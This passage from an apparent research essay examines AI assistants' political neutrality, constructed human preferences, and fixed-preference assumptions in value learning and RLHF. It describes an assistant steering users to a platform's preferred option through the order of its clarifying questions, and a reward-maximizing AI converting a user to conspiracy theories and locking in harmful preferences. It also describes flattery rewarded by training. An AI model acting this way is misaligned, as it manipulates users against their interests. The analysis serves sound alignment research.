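A neutral effect would sometimes be a bad goal even if an assistant could achieve it. Suppose half the people who ask about the cap support it beforehand, and an accurate summary of research on earlier caps reduces support to 44%. To return support to 50%, the assistant would have to withhold some findings or exaggerate the case for the cap. It would then be treating the two sides unequally, and its users would know less.

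### Why neutrality may be impossible for AI

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It argues that no AI system can fully achieve this, and some of its reasons would apply to any adviser. A moderate view is still a political view, so there is no neutral point on the spectrum. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

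The point about values is the least convincing of these. Patten replies that people can be neutral for reasons that aren't neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, and it would still be neutral in that dispute. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values like tolerance.

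The point about inaction is much stronger. Iwasa retells an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which a father refuses to intervene in a quarrel between his children, knowing that the older one will win. Raz thought the father might be neutral but was unfair to the younger child, whereas Fisher and colleagues would deny that he was neutral. On either view, the younger child has grounds for complaint. Similarly, if landlords have put a leaflet through every door in the city, an assistant that won't discuss the cap leaves Ruth with only the landlords' arguments.

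Fisher and colleagues also give practical reasons. Training data and the people who rate answers have political leanings, which can bias a model even if nobody intends it. Models' answers also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give Ruth a slanted answer.

They recommend approximating neutrality anyway, and quote Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. People also have to agree on a baseline before they can say how far someone has departed from neutrality, a difficulty that Raz raised and that also arises for assistants.

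### Eight approximations and one vote

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Four of them concern single answers, and each would give Ruth a different reply about the rent cap.

The assistant could refuse to advise her. Refusal is safe, easy to understand and even-handed, but it doesn't help her. It could also do harm if the assistant refused to explain her existing rights as a tenant. If the assistant refused only requests to argue against the cap, it would be biased overall.

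An assistant using avoidance gives a related fact instead of answering the question, such as that four in ten homes in the city are rented. This is more useful than a refusal, but facts can suggest a side. If the assistant mentions that rents rose by 9% last year, Ruth may take it as support for the rent cap.

Fisher and colleagues formally define avoidance as giving an answer that is more than a certain distance from the one the user would prefer. Iwasa illustrates what is odd about this kind of neutrality with three people who want −4, 1 and 6 units of something. No amount is equally far from what each of them wants, because the midpoint between −4 and 6 is what the third person wants. A supply of 1,000 units is almost equally far from all three amounts but is no use to any of them, and an evasive answer is neutral in much the same way.

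Reasonable pluralism means presenting every reasonable view. This would give Ruth the most information, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and Rawls deliberately left that word vague. The answer may also be too long to take in, and weak arguments can look as credible as strong ones if they get equal space.

With output transparency, the assistant can take a side but labels its bias. It might recommend the cap and add that it gave more weight to current tenants than to people who will need homes later. This is honest, but Fisher and colleagues report that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias. In the e-book experiment, many people chose sponsored books despite the labels.

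Three techniques apply to a whole system. Under uniform neutrality, tenants and landlords get the same answer, and the assistant treats comparable topics alike. That answer can still be slanted, and Ruth can't find out what the cap would do to her own rent. Under reflective neutrality, the assistant instead mirrors each user's bias, as a therapist might repeat a patient's thoughts back to them. This hardly seems neutral in effect, given the evidence that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain of their views. System transparency means publishing a system's leanings. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would, for example, separate economic from social leanings and identify sources of bias such as the training data.

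Their final technique, neutrality through diversity, relies on people having a choice of assistants with different biases. Ruth would need to consult several of them, or at least know which way each one leans. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models had a liberal bias, so the necessary variety did not yet exist.

None of the eight techniques for approximating neutrality meets all five of Fisher and colleagues' criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Uniform neutrality comes closest, lacking only user control. Some techniques also conflict, since an assistant can't give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user. "More neutral" therefore has no single meaning, and a developer that promises to approximate neutrality should say which kind it means.

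Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, now old, to see which of the techniques for single answers they used. GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time on a small sample. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers.

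The researchers thought some questions needed no neutrality, including ones based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave several views on 69% of these. Someone has to decide which questions count as contested, and that decision can't be neutral. Patten accepts this for the state, which he thinks owes no neutrality to ways of life hostile to other people's self-determination.

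### What developers promise

Companies may have no duty to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues apply the same principles to private developers as to states, though they note that American law protects companies' freedom of speech. Patten thinks governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. A developer whose assistant advises a large share of a city's voters seems closer to a government in this respect than to an individual.

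The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The defaults in its first version, from 2024, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi. An assistant can follow this as a rule about its aims, but if the rule covered effects, it would forbid correcting Ruth's figure for inland pay.

thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are about procedure, and the second comes close to neutrality of treatment, since it suggests the assistant should be as ready to present the case against the cap as the case for it. Another rule prohibits models from facilitating targeted manipulation of political views, which restricts the means of influence whichever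 side uses them. None of these rules guarantees anything about what users will end up believing.

The two rules on viewpoints were user-level defaults, which the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users and developers override. A landlords' association could therefore build a product on an OpenAI model and have it argue openly against the cap. The commitment applies only when no user or developer has asked for something else.

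OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) addresses aims more directly. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rather than pursue that goal autonomously. It justifies this restraint by saying that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so its reason, like that of Patten's state, is not itself neutral.

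In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political ones. These are also commitments about procedure, which is what the two companies' published tests measure. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, compares a model's answers to paired requests from opposing political perspectives. OpenAI's, from October 2025, varies the political slant of the questions on each topic and checks the answers for problems such as covering only one side.

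Both tests grade a model's answers but don't measure how those answers affect readers. A model could pass by writing equally good leaflets for and against the cap and still help one side more, because more of that side's supporters ask for leaflets.

### Whether a neutral aim is enough

It is doubtful that a trained model has aims of the relevant kind. Training adjusts a model until its answers score well, and this may not produce anything that tries to affect how people vote. A model without aims would count as neutral in its aims whatever its answers did to people, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy can lead people to diet without aiming to. The promise of neutral aims is more meaningful if it concerns the developer's aims.

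But a developer can have neutral aims and still produce a slanted assistant. If most of the people who rate answers are tenants, they may slightly prefer answers that favour the cap, and training will reinforce that preference. The earlier finding that models scored cities differently depending on the language of the question may be a similar case, since it seems unlikely that any developer wanted that difference.

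A neutral aim seems to count for little once the developer knows that its effect favors one side. Suppose the developer trains its assistant to be brief, then finds that brief answers raise support for the cap by six points, because the case for the cap fits into one sentence and the case against takes a paragraph. The developer can truthfully say that it only wants short answers. Patten gives a similar example of a state that establishes the majority religion purely to strengthen its own authority. The state isn't trying to promote that religion for its own sake, but most people would deny that it was neutral.

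Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, reports an argument by Michael Pendlebury that helps explain this reaction. If a policy disadvantages a group, its members can reasonably give less weight to the policy's neutral justification. Opponents of the cap might have accepted brevity as a good enough reason before anyone knew the cap's effect, but once they know it, they can fairly ask for a better one.

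Judging an assistant's neutrality by how it treats each side, instead of by its aims, helps only partly, because equal treatment is hard to define. Patten imagines a philanthropist who can give two projects the same amount of money, whether or not they then do equally well. Answers have no unit comparable to money. The assistant could give each side the same number of words, the same number of arguments, or space in proportion to the evidence, and these methods would often produce different answers.

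Neutral aims and procedures are still worth having. Anyone can test whether a procedure is neutral by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the two answers, without knowing what users would otherwise have believed. Aims are harder to check from outside. But the problem of hidden intentions, which Fisher and colleagues raise, is less serious for a company than for a person, because an auditor could read the company's instructions, training data and contracts.

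Such commitments would also rule out the worst abuses. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot steered people towards sponsored books mainly when it was instructed to persuade them. A developer would prevent most of that steering by not giving such instructions or letting anyone pay for them.

Developers can also measure effects without promising to make them neutral. Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that other considerations can override, and a developer could treat a lopsided effect as a reason to examine the answer that caused it. If support for the cap fell by six points because people read an accurate summary of the research, the developer should keep the answer as it is. But if the answer raised support by six points because it was too short to explain the case against the cap, adding a second paragraph might fix it.

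## Whether users have preferences to discover, and what asking does to them

A developer worried about slanted answers might have its assistant ask more and tell less. Before saying anything about the three cities, the assistant could ask Ruth how much she cares about pay, rent and her sister, and then work out which city suits her. This is elicitation, which means any procedure that tries to find out preferences, such as questions, ratings or comparisons. The plan rests on two doubtful assumptions: that Ruth already has preferences for the questions to uncover, and that the questions don't change them.

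### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Much of the evidence against the first assumption comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between bets and also put a price on each one. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted, Sarah Lichtenstein questions a college student about these two:

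| Bet | If he wins | If he loses | Average result | His three bids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | −150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 400 points (35 in 36) | −100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose B over A all three times, but each time he bid more for A. When Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

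He would lose money if he acted on his answers. Going by his last bids, he should be willing to pay 550 points for A, swap it for B, which he prefers, and sell B for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and someone could offer him the same three trades again.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people do the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough, so the 1,600 points have too much influence on the price. Someone choosing has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight.

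*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real stakes in Las Vegas. In a typical pair of bets, each was worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments meant to discredit the finding. They addressed thirteen possible flaws, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

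*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews these experiments and others that don't involve gambling. In one, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them did both. Choosing prompts people to look for good reasons, and there are nobler reasons for clean air. Naming a price makes them think of things that have prices. An assistant that asks Ruth which city she prefers may therefore hear about her sister, while one that asks how much extra pay would make up for living far away may hear mostly about money.

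Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when someone asks about them, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than reading them off a "master list". He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment. People take many such decisions to AI assistants.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

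Constructed preferences can look consistent. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and a better wine above an ordinary one.

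Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, and that their first decision narrows it. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Her number is 25, and for no particular reason she agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. She then has to value the rare bottle at more than $25. Her later answers will be consistent, as if they came from stable tastes, but they all depend on an arbitrary first answer.

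If a preference is a ranking, the experiment supports both sides. The students had rankings, at least between similar products, but no settled idea of how much money those products were worth. Ruth is probably in the same position. She knows that she prefers low rent to high rent and living near her sister to living far away. The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in her table represent how much of one thing she would give up for another, and she is more likely to make up those weights on the spot than her rankings.

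The social security effect is famous, but its size is uncertain. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random or people had money at stake, and both conditions applied to the students in the social security study. Attempts to repeat the finding with prices have had mixed results, though Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that one reported failure was entirely consistent with the original. Preference reversals are better evidence that preferences are constructed, because hostile economists tried hard to eliminate them and failed.

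### Tastes that experience reveals

Plott later offered a different interpretation of such results, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have stable tastes but need practice and feedback to discover them, and inconsistent answers are mistakes that come from inexperience.

Some evidence suggests that people do have preferences to discover. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, it is hard to tell whether the participants discovered their real tastes or only learned to give consistent answers, which people can do even when their first answer is arbitrary.

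A second experiment by Ariely and colleagues supports the latter explanation. They played an unpleasant 30-second sound to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then said nine times how much they would need to be paid to hear sounds of different lengths, often hearing the sounds in between. People who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40. The participants knew exactly what they were pricing, and the gap did not shrink as they gained experience.

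The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson made a different case for stable tastes in 2008. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his article, he argued that researchers had exaggerated the role of construction by using methods likely to produce it, and that "inherent" preferences are common and important. These are dispositions to like or dislike things, perhaps even things that don't exist yet. They are clearest when someone tries the thing in question. Ruth might love swimming in cold water, even if she has never done it and would say no if asked.

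One reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), calls the idea of an inherent preference unclear and points out that preferences can be both constructed and stable. It adds that construction can affect both people's predictions about an experience and their enjoyment of it. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats experience as the final test. If months of warm conversation about the sea make Ruth enjoy the coast more, her enjoyment doesn't show that she would have liked it anyway.

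Different views can fit different requests. The discovered view is most plausible where people can try things easily and often, and the constructed view where they must trade off different kinds of things they have rarely weighed against each other.

| Request to an assistant | What the user probably brings to it | View that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book the usual aisle seat | A ranking settled over many flights | Discovered, and already found |
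| Find a comfortable mattress | A body that will suit some mattresses, but little idea which | Inherent, or still to be discovered |
| Choose between three cities | Firm views on each consideration, but no settled weights | Constructed |
| Decide whether to have an operation | Strong hopes and fears, and no experience of the result | Constructed |
| Say which of two polite greetings is better | Possibly nothing | Neither |

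Few people move to a new city often enough to learn from repetition, so Plott's hypothesis is little help to Ruth even if it is true. She might have stable tastes but have to decide before she can find out what they are.

### How a question or a choice leaves a trace

The second assumption was that asking people about their preferences does not change them. In 1993 the marketing researchers Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein reported that asking households whether they intended to buy a car or a computer made them more likely to buy one. Psychologists call this the mere-measurement effect. Later meta-analyses found that asking about intentions tends to change behaviour, but only slightly on average.

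A common explanation is that the question reminds the person of an attitude she already has, which then guides what she does. If so, the effect doesn't require constructed preferences. An assistant that asks Ruth whether she plans to move this year may make her a little more likely to move, without favouring any city.

The finding that people value an option more after choosing it goes back to 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and rate the products again. Hundreds of later experiments used the same design.

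Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this design can produce the result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Ruth's liking for the capital is 7 out of 10 and her liking for the inland city is 5, but her ratings vary a little from day to day. On Monday she gives both cities 6. She will then probably choose the capital, because she likes it more. On Tuesday her most likely ratings are 7 and 5, so the gap has grown from 0 to 2 although her liking for each city hasn't changed. Her choice revealed a preference that Monday's ratings didn't show. Chen and Risen confirmed that the gap widens even when people choose after both ratings, so the choice can't have caused the change.

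Researchers have since removed this flaw, for example by having people choose between options they couldn't identify, so that the choice revealed nothing about their tastes. Choosing still changed how people later rated the options. The effect therefore seems to be real, although the original experiments exaggerated it.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes experiments on choice blindness in which people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had never made. In later experiments, the false choice influenced people's next choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Their earlier preferences can't explain these shifts, because the shifts went against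 them.

Assistants that remember past conversations could have this effect by mistake. Suppose Ruth once asked about ferry timetables, and the assistant later begins an answer with "Since you'd rather live near the water". If she doesn't notice the error, she may start looking for reasons the statement is true. Choice blindness seems less likely for things people care strongly about, since Wu reports that people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving moral and political views. Even so, an assistant should check its inferences about a user before treating them as things the user said.

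### What clarifying questions do

Assistants often ask clarifying questions before answering a vague request. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant. The assistant asks whether she prefers meat or fish, elegant or informal, and what her budget is. Each question is reasonable, but by the end she may feel that the assistant chose for her.

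The article is based on a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026). Each of n items has a value vᵢ to the user and a value πᵢ to the platform. The user doesn't know her values in advance. Each question divides the remaining items into groups. She learns only the average value to her of each group, and picks the group with the highest average. This continues until she picks a group with one item.

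Ruth's case shows how much this allows. Suppose she hasn't looked closely at any of the cities, but would arrive at her earlier totals if she did (5.9 for the capital, 5.7 for the inland city and 5.3 for the coast).

| First question | Averages she compares | Where she ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital, or one of the other two? | 5.9 and 5.5 | Capital |
| The inland city, or one of the other two? | 5.7 and 5.6 | Inland city |
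| The coastal city, or one of the other two? | 5.3 and 5.8 | Capital, after a second question |

A platform that earns more when people move inland would ask the second question. Ruth would answer honestly, the assistant would tell her nothing false, and her tastes would not change, but she would end up in her second-best city. Banchio and colleagues prove that, given what she learns along the way, she never wishes she had picked a different group at an earlier step.

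They also prove that such steering has limits. The user always ends up with an item whose value to her is at least the average across all items, here 5.63, so no series of questions could send Ruth to the coast. The platform also doesn't know her values, so it has to guess which question will work. Any fixed sequence of questions can fail badly, but if the platform randomises well, it can guarantee itself on average at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could have earned by knowing her values, where n is the number of items. That is half for three cities and 1/39 for forty flats.

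Banchio's article presents randomisation as essential for these systems to work properly. This could mislead readers, because the paper's guarantee concerns the platform's payoff rather than the user's. The model is also purely theoretical. It describes a search through a large catalogue better than it describes Ruth's decision, because real users can look at three cities one by one.

In that model, questions change only the route through the options, but real questions can also change how much weight a user gives each consideration. If the assistant asks Ruth how important it is to be near her sister, she may give that more weight, as she might if an answer mentioned her sister first. It is uncertain how often clarifying questions change decisions this way, because most of the evidence for constructed preferences comes from surveys, gambles and prices rather than conversations with assistants.

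An assistant can't avoid shaping preferences by asking about everything. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, divides each of six tasks into three decisions, and its assistant asks about two of them. The researchers pick an option at random for the third. A commercial assistant would fill that gap with its own default, and the user might pay less attention to the part it didn't ask about.

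The form of the question matters too. An assistant can ask about attributes ("How much does rent matter?") or about items ("Would you like this flat?"), and the research on reversals suggests that the two forms can lead the same person to different rankings. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that users mostly favour attribute questions early in a conversation, when their needs are vague, and that the best form varies by stage. This makes sense for convenience, but if people are constructing their preferences, early questions also have the most influence.

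Designers disagree about the purpose of an assistant's questions. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a system that treats asking questions as a way to measure preferences. It keeps a probability distribution over what the user wants and picks questions adaptively to narrow it. In simulated conversations about investments with personas, it made better early recommendations than the alternatives. If each persona's preferences were fixed, as is usual, the simulation can show how quickly a system finds them but not whether the questions would have changed a real investor's willingness to take risks.

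*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues instead that agents should help people construct preferences. In its human study, people shopping for an imaginary sweater were asked about ten features, including shoulder style and whether it had a belt. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or say they were unsure and ask for examples. If an unsure participant then wrote down a preference, the researchers counted this as evidence that she had formed one. That seems too generous, because people often answer questions they have no opinion on. The written answer also doesn't show whether different examples would have given her a different preference. Letting people say they don't care is an improvement, since shoppers don't need a preference about every feature.

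### People who rate answers for a living

The same questions apply to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. An annotator comparing two answers about a friend's drinking, for example, has to pick one even if she has never thought about how an assistant should handle the subject.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research about "non-attitudes", answers that people give without having an opinion. The researchers searched PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers, for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the constructed preferences involved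 a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive, and the same person rated it 87 and then 54.

These figures describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings are empty. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. Their ratings were usually similar when two requests meant the same thing in different words, with 71% of pairs within 15 points and 17% more than 30 points apart.

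Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. The lower ratings may be partly an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the less consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

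The wording of the instructions can also determine what an annotator is judging. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used questions intended to push people towards one or another mathematical model of preference. One question was which of two paths through a task "reflects better decision-making", and another was which "has better immediate outcomes". A driver who takes the sensible road but meets an unexpected traffic jam has made a good decision with a poor immediate outcome. An annotator could honestly give opposite answers to the two questions, and a developer who saw only the answers wouldn't know which standard she had used.

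Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected reply as the chosen one when asking for their reasons. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", though it contained factual errors. The result suggests that asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to check them. It isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because real labelling platforms don't swap answers.

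Wu also reversed some labels on purpose before training reward models. When 30% of the labels were wrong, errors in close calls did much more damage than errors in the clearest pairs, causing one model to reverse 40% of its preferences rather than 23%. Annotators are also most likely to be making up their minds while labeling when the call is close.

Annotators' standards may also change during the work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", meaning that labels change over time, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. Work by Ariely and colleagues suggests how a standard might form. An annotator whose first pair sets a short answer against a thorough one might pick the thorough one for no strong reason, remember doing so, and favour thoroughness for the rest of the week. A colleague who happened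 to pick a short answer first might favour brevity instead.

Both annotators would pass a test for consistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as one sign of a genuine preference. Such a test helps catch people who have no view, but it can't show that a view existed before the job began. Calibration tasks would make the two annotators agree, but partly by teaching them what the developer wants them to prefer.

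### What an assistant owes to either kind of preference

If Ruth's weights are constructed, an assistant that asks about them helps make them. Slovic quotes a comparison between archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and architects, who build something they can defend. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about shared medical decisions, which are usually defended on the grounds that the doctor supplies information and the patient supplies the values. If patients form their values while the doctor is explaining the options, the two roles can't be separated in this way, and the doctor should help construct those values consciously and without dominating the patient.

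If Ruth had no weights before the assistant asked its question, the question can't have distorted them. It still influenced her if a search engine or a human adviser would have led her to different weights. But she would have constructed those weights too, so the comparison can't show which are really hers. It is better to judge her weights by how she arrived at them, including whether she saw the main considerations and whether someone else's interests determined which came up first.

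If her preferences are there to be discovered, the assistant can be wrong about them. It can send her to the inland city when she would have been happier in the capital, as in the model by Banchio and colleagues, without changing her tastes. It can also affect which places she tries. If she never visits the coast, she won't learn that she would have loved it, and an assistant that takes her lack of interest as settled will stop mentioning it.

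An assistant often can't tell which kind of preference it is dealing with, but some ways of asking make sense for both. It can ask Ruth which city she prefers, and then how much extra pay would persuade her to live in another. If her answers conflict, it should show her the conflict rather than average them. She can then correct a mistake if her preference was already settled, or learn that her weights aren't settled yet. The assistant should also accept "I don't know", and it could suggest that she spend a week in each city before it asks again.

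## The assumption of fixed preferences in value learning

If the assistant asks Ruth again in six months, she may give different answers. Standard methods of value learning treat such a difference as error because they assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the system learns and acts.

### Where the assumption enters

Inverse reinforcement learning, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in 2000, looks for "the reward function being optimized". A reward function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the person wants it, and the method assumes the person has only one such function. If Ruth spent the winter looking at flats in the capital and the spring looking at flats on the coast, the algorithm would search for a single set of wants that explained both.

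*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more interactive form of value learning, an example of what are now called assistance games. A human and a robot both earn points according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The formal definition represents her preferences with "static reward parameters".

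In one example, the parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a person cares about paperclips relative to staples. She makes two items herself, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her number is 0.7 and she makes two paperclips. The robot sensibly makes 90 more, which are worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 to her. If her number had fallen to 0.3 before the robot acted, the paperclips would be worth only 27 to her, and 90 staples would have been worth 63. The robot starts out uncertain about her number, but this doesn't help, because the number is fixed in the model.

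For chat assistants, the assumption usually enters through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the most common basis for reward models. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has the score r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that this requires a single function r to underlie all the comparisons.

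Suppose Ruth compares two kinds of answer 100 times in January and 100 times in June. A sets out both sides of a decision, and B only makes a recommendation.

| Data | How often Ruth picks A | Score gap, r(A) − r(B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 80% | 1.39 |
| June | 30% | −0.85 |
| Both months pooled | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled gap describes someone with a slight preference for A, which Ruth did not have in either month. An assistant trained on it would keep giving her A in June, when she would pick B seven times out of ten.

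Two people who firmly disagreed could produce the same pooled record as one person who changed their mind. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that one reward function can't always represent annotators whose preferences differ. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on comparisons, but *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) shows that they also assume fixed preferences. Both kinds of method treat a change of mind as noise in the data.

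### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. In the usual model, a rule gives the probability of each next situation s′ after the AI takes action a in situation s. In theirs, the rule also covers the person's next state:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The AI's actions can therefore change the person who scores them. The same person can also score the same action differently at different times, so a developer has to decide which scores count.

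In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

| Bob's state | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the developer scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, much as a feed that learns from clicks does. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 when doing nothing would have scored 10, so the AI falls 110 points behind. After that, Bob wants conspiracy theories, and showing him one earns 100 per step instead of 10. The AI is still 20 points behind after two steps but 70 ahead after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob immediately and keep showing him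 conspiracy theories, even though nobody designed it to spread them.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts in his original state, since ten steps of conspiracy theories would score −1,000. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer first measures his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he returned to his original state by chance, the AI would convert him again, because his new objections wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

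Serving someone's initial preferences can even mean changing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and energised Diana scores it at +100, and the rest of the numbers also match Bob's. Although the original Bob seems like the one to trust, many people would side with the energised Diana, whom the AI has changed. No rule that uses only the numbers can both protect the original Bob and have the AI nudge Diana to exercise.

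One reply is that the numbers omit what distinguishes the two cases, such as the false beliefs that conspiracy theories give Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on such omissions, but they doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information. Their doubt seems right for a general-purpose assistant, though a developer could still write a specific rule for a case as clear as Bob's.

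The example also assumes that Bob's scores in his two states are on the same scale. Otherwise, adding −100 from one state to +100 from the other is meaningless. But if the scores are comparable, someone who thinks only satisfaction at each moment matters could conclude that the AI ought to convert him. The numbers are invented, and Carroll and colleagues offer their examples to prove that these failures are possible, not to show how common they are.

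Training a chat assistant on ratings of single answers can still reward it for changing what people want, because people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer has already changed the rater's preferences, the changed person scores it. Converting Bob then becomes worthwhile after one step instead of three, earning 100 points compared with 10 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chat assistants resembles this, and that it may help explain why assistants flatter people.

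Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which scores should count, and conclude that each either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to inaction, which in Bob's and Diana's cases means doing nothing. The failure of these eight rules doesn't prove that no good rule exists. Carroll and colleagues also note that people help one another acceptably without such a rule.

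One mathematical defense of fixed preferences is that a single fixed reward function is still enough if it takes the person's state as an input. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a developer has settled which scores count, an ordinary model with a single reward function can express the decision. But the developer still has to choose which scores count, and the usual methods build in a choice without anyone noticing.

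### How much preferences change in ordinary life

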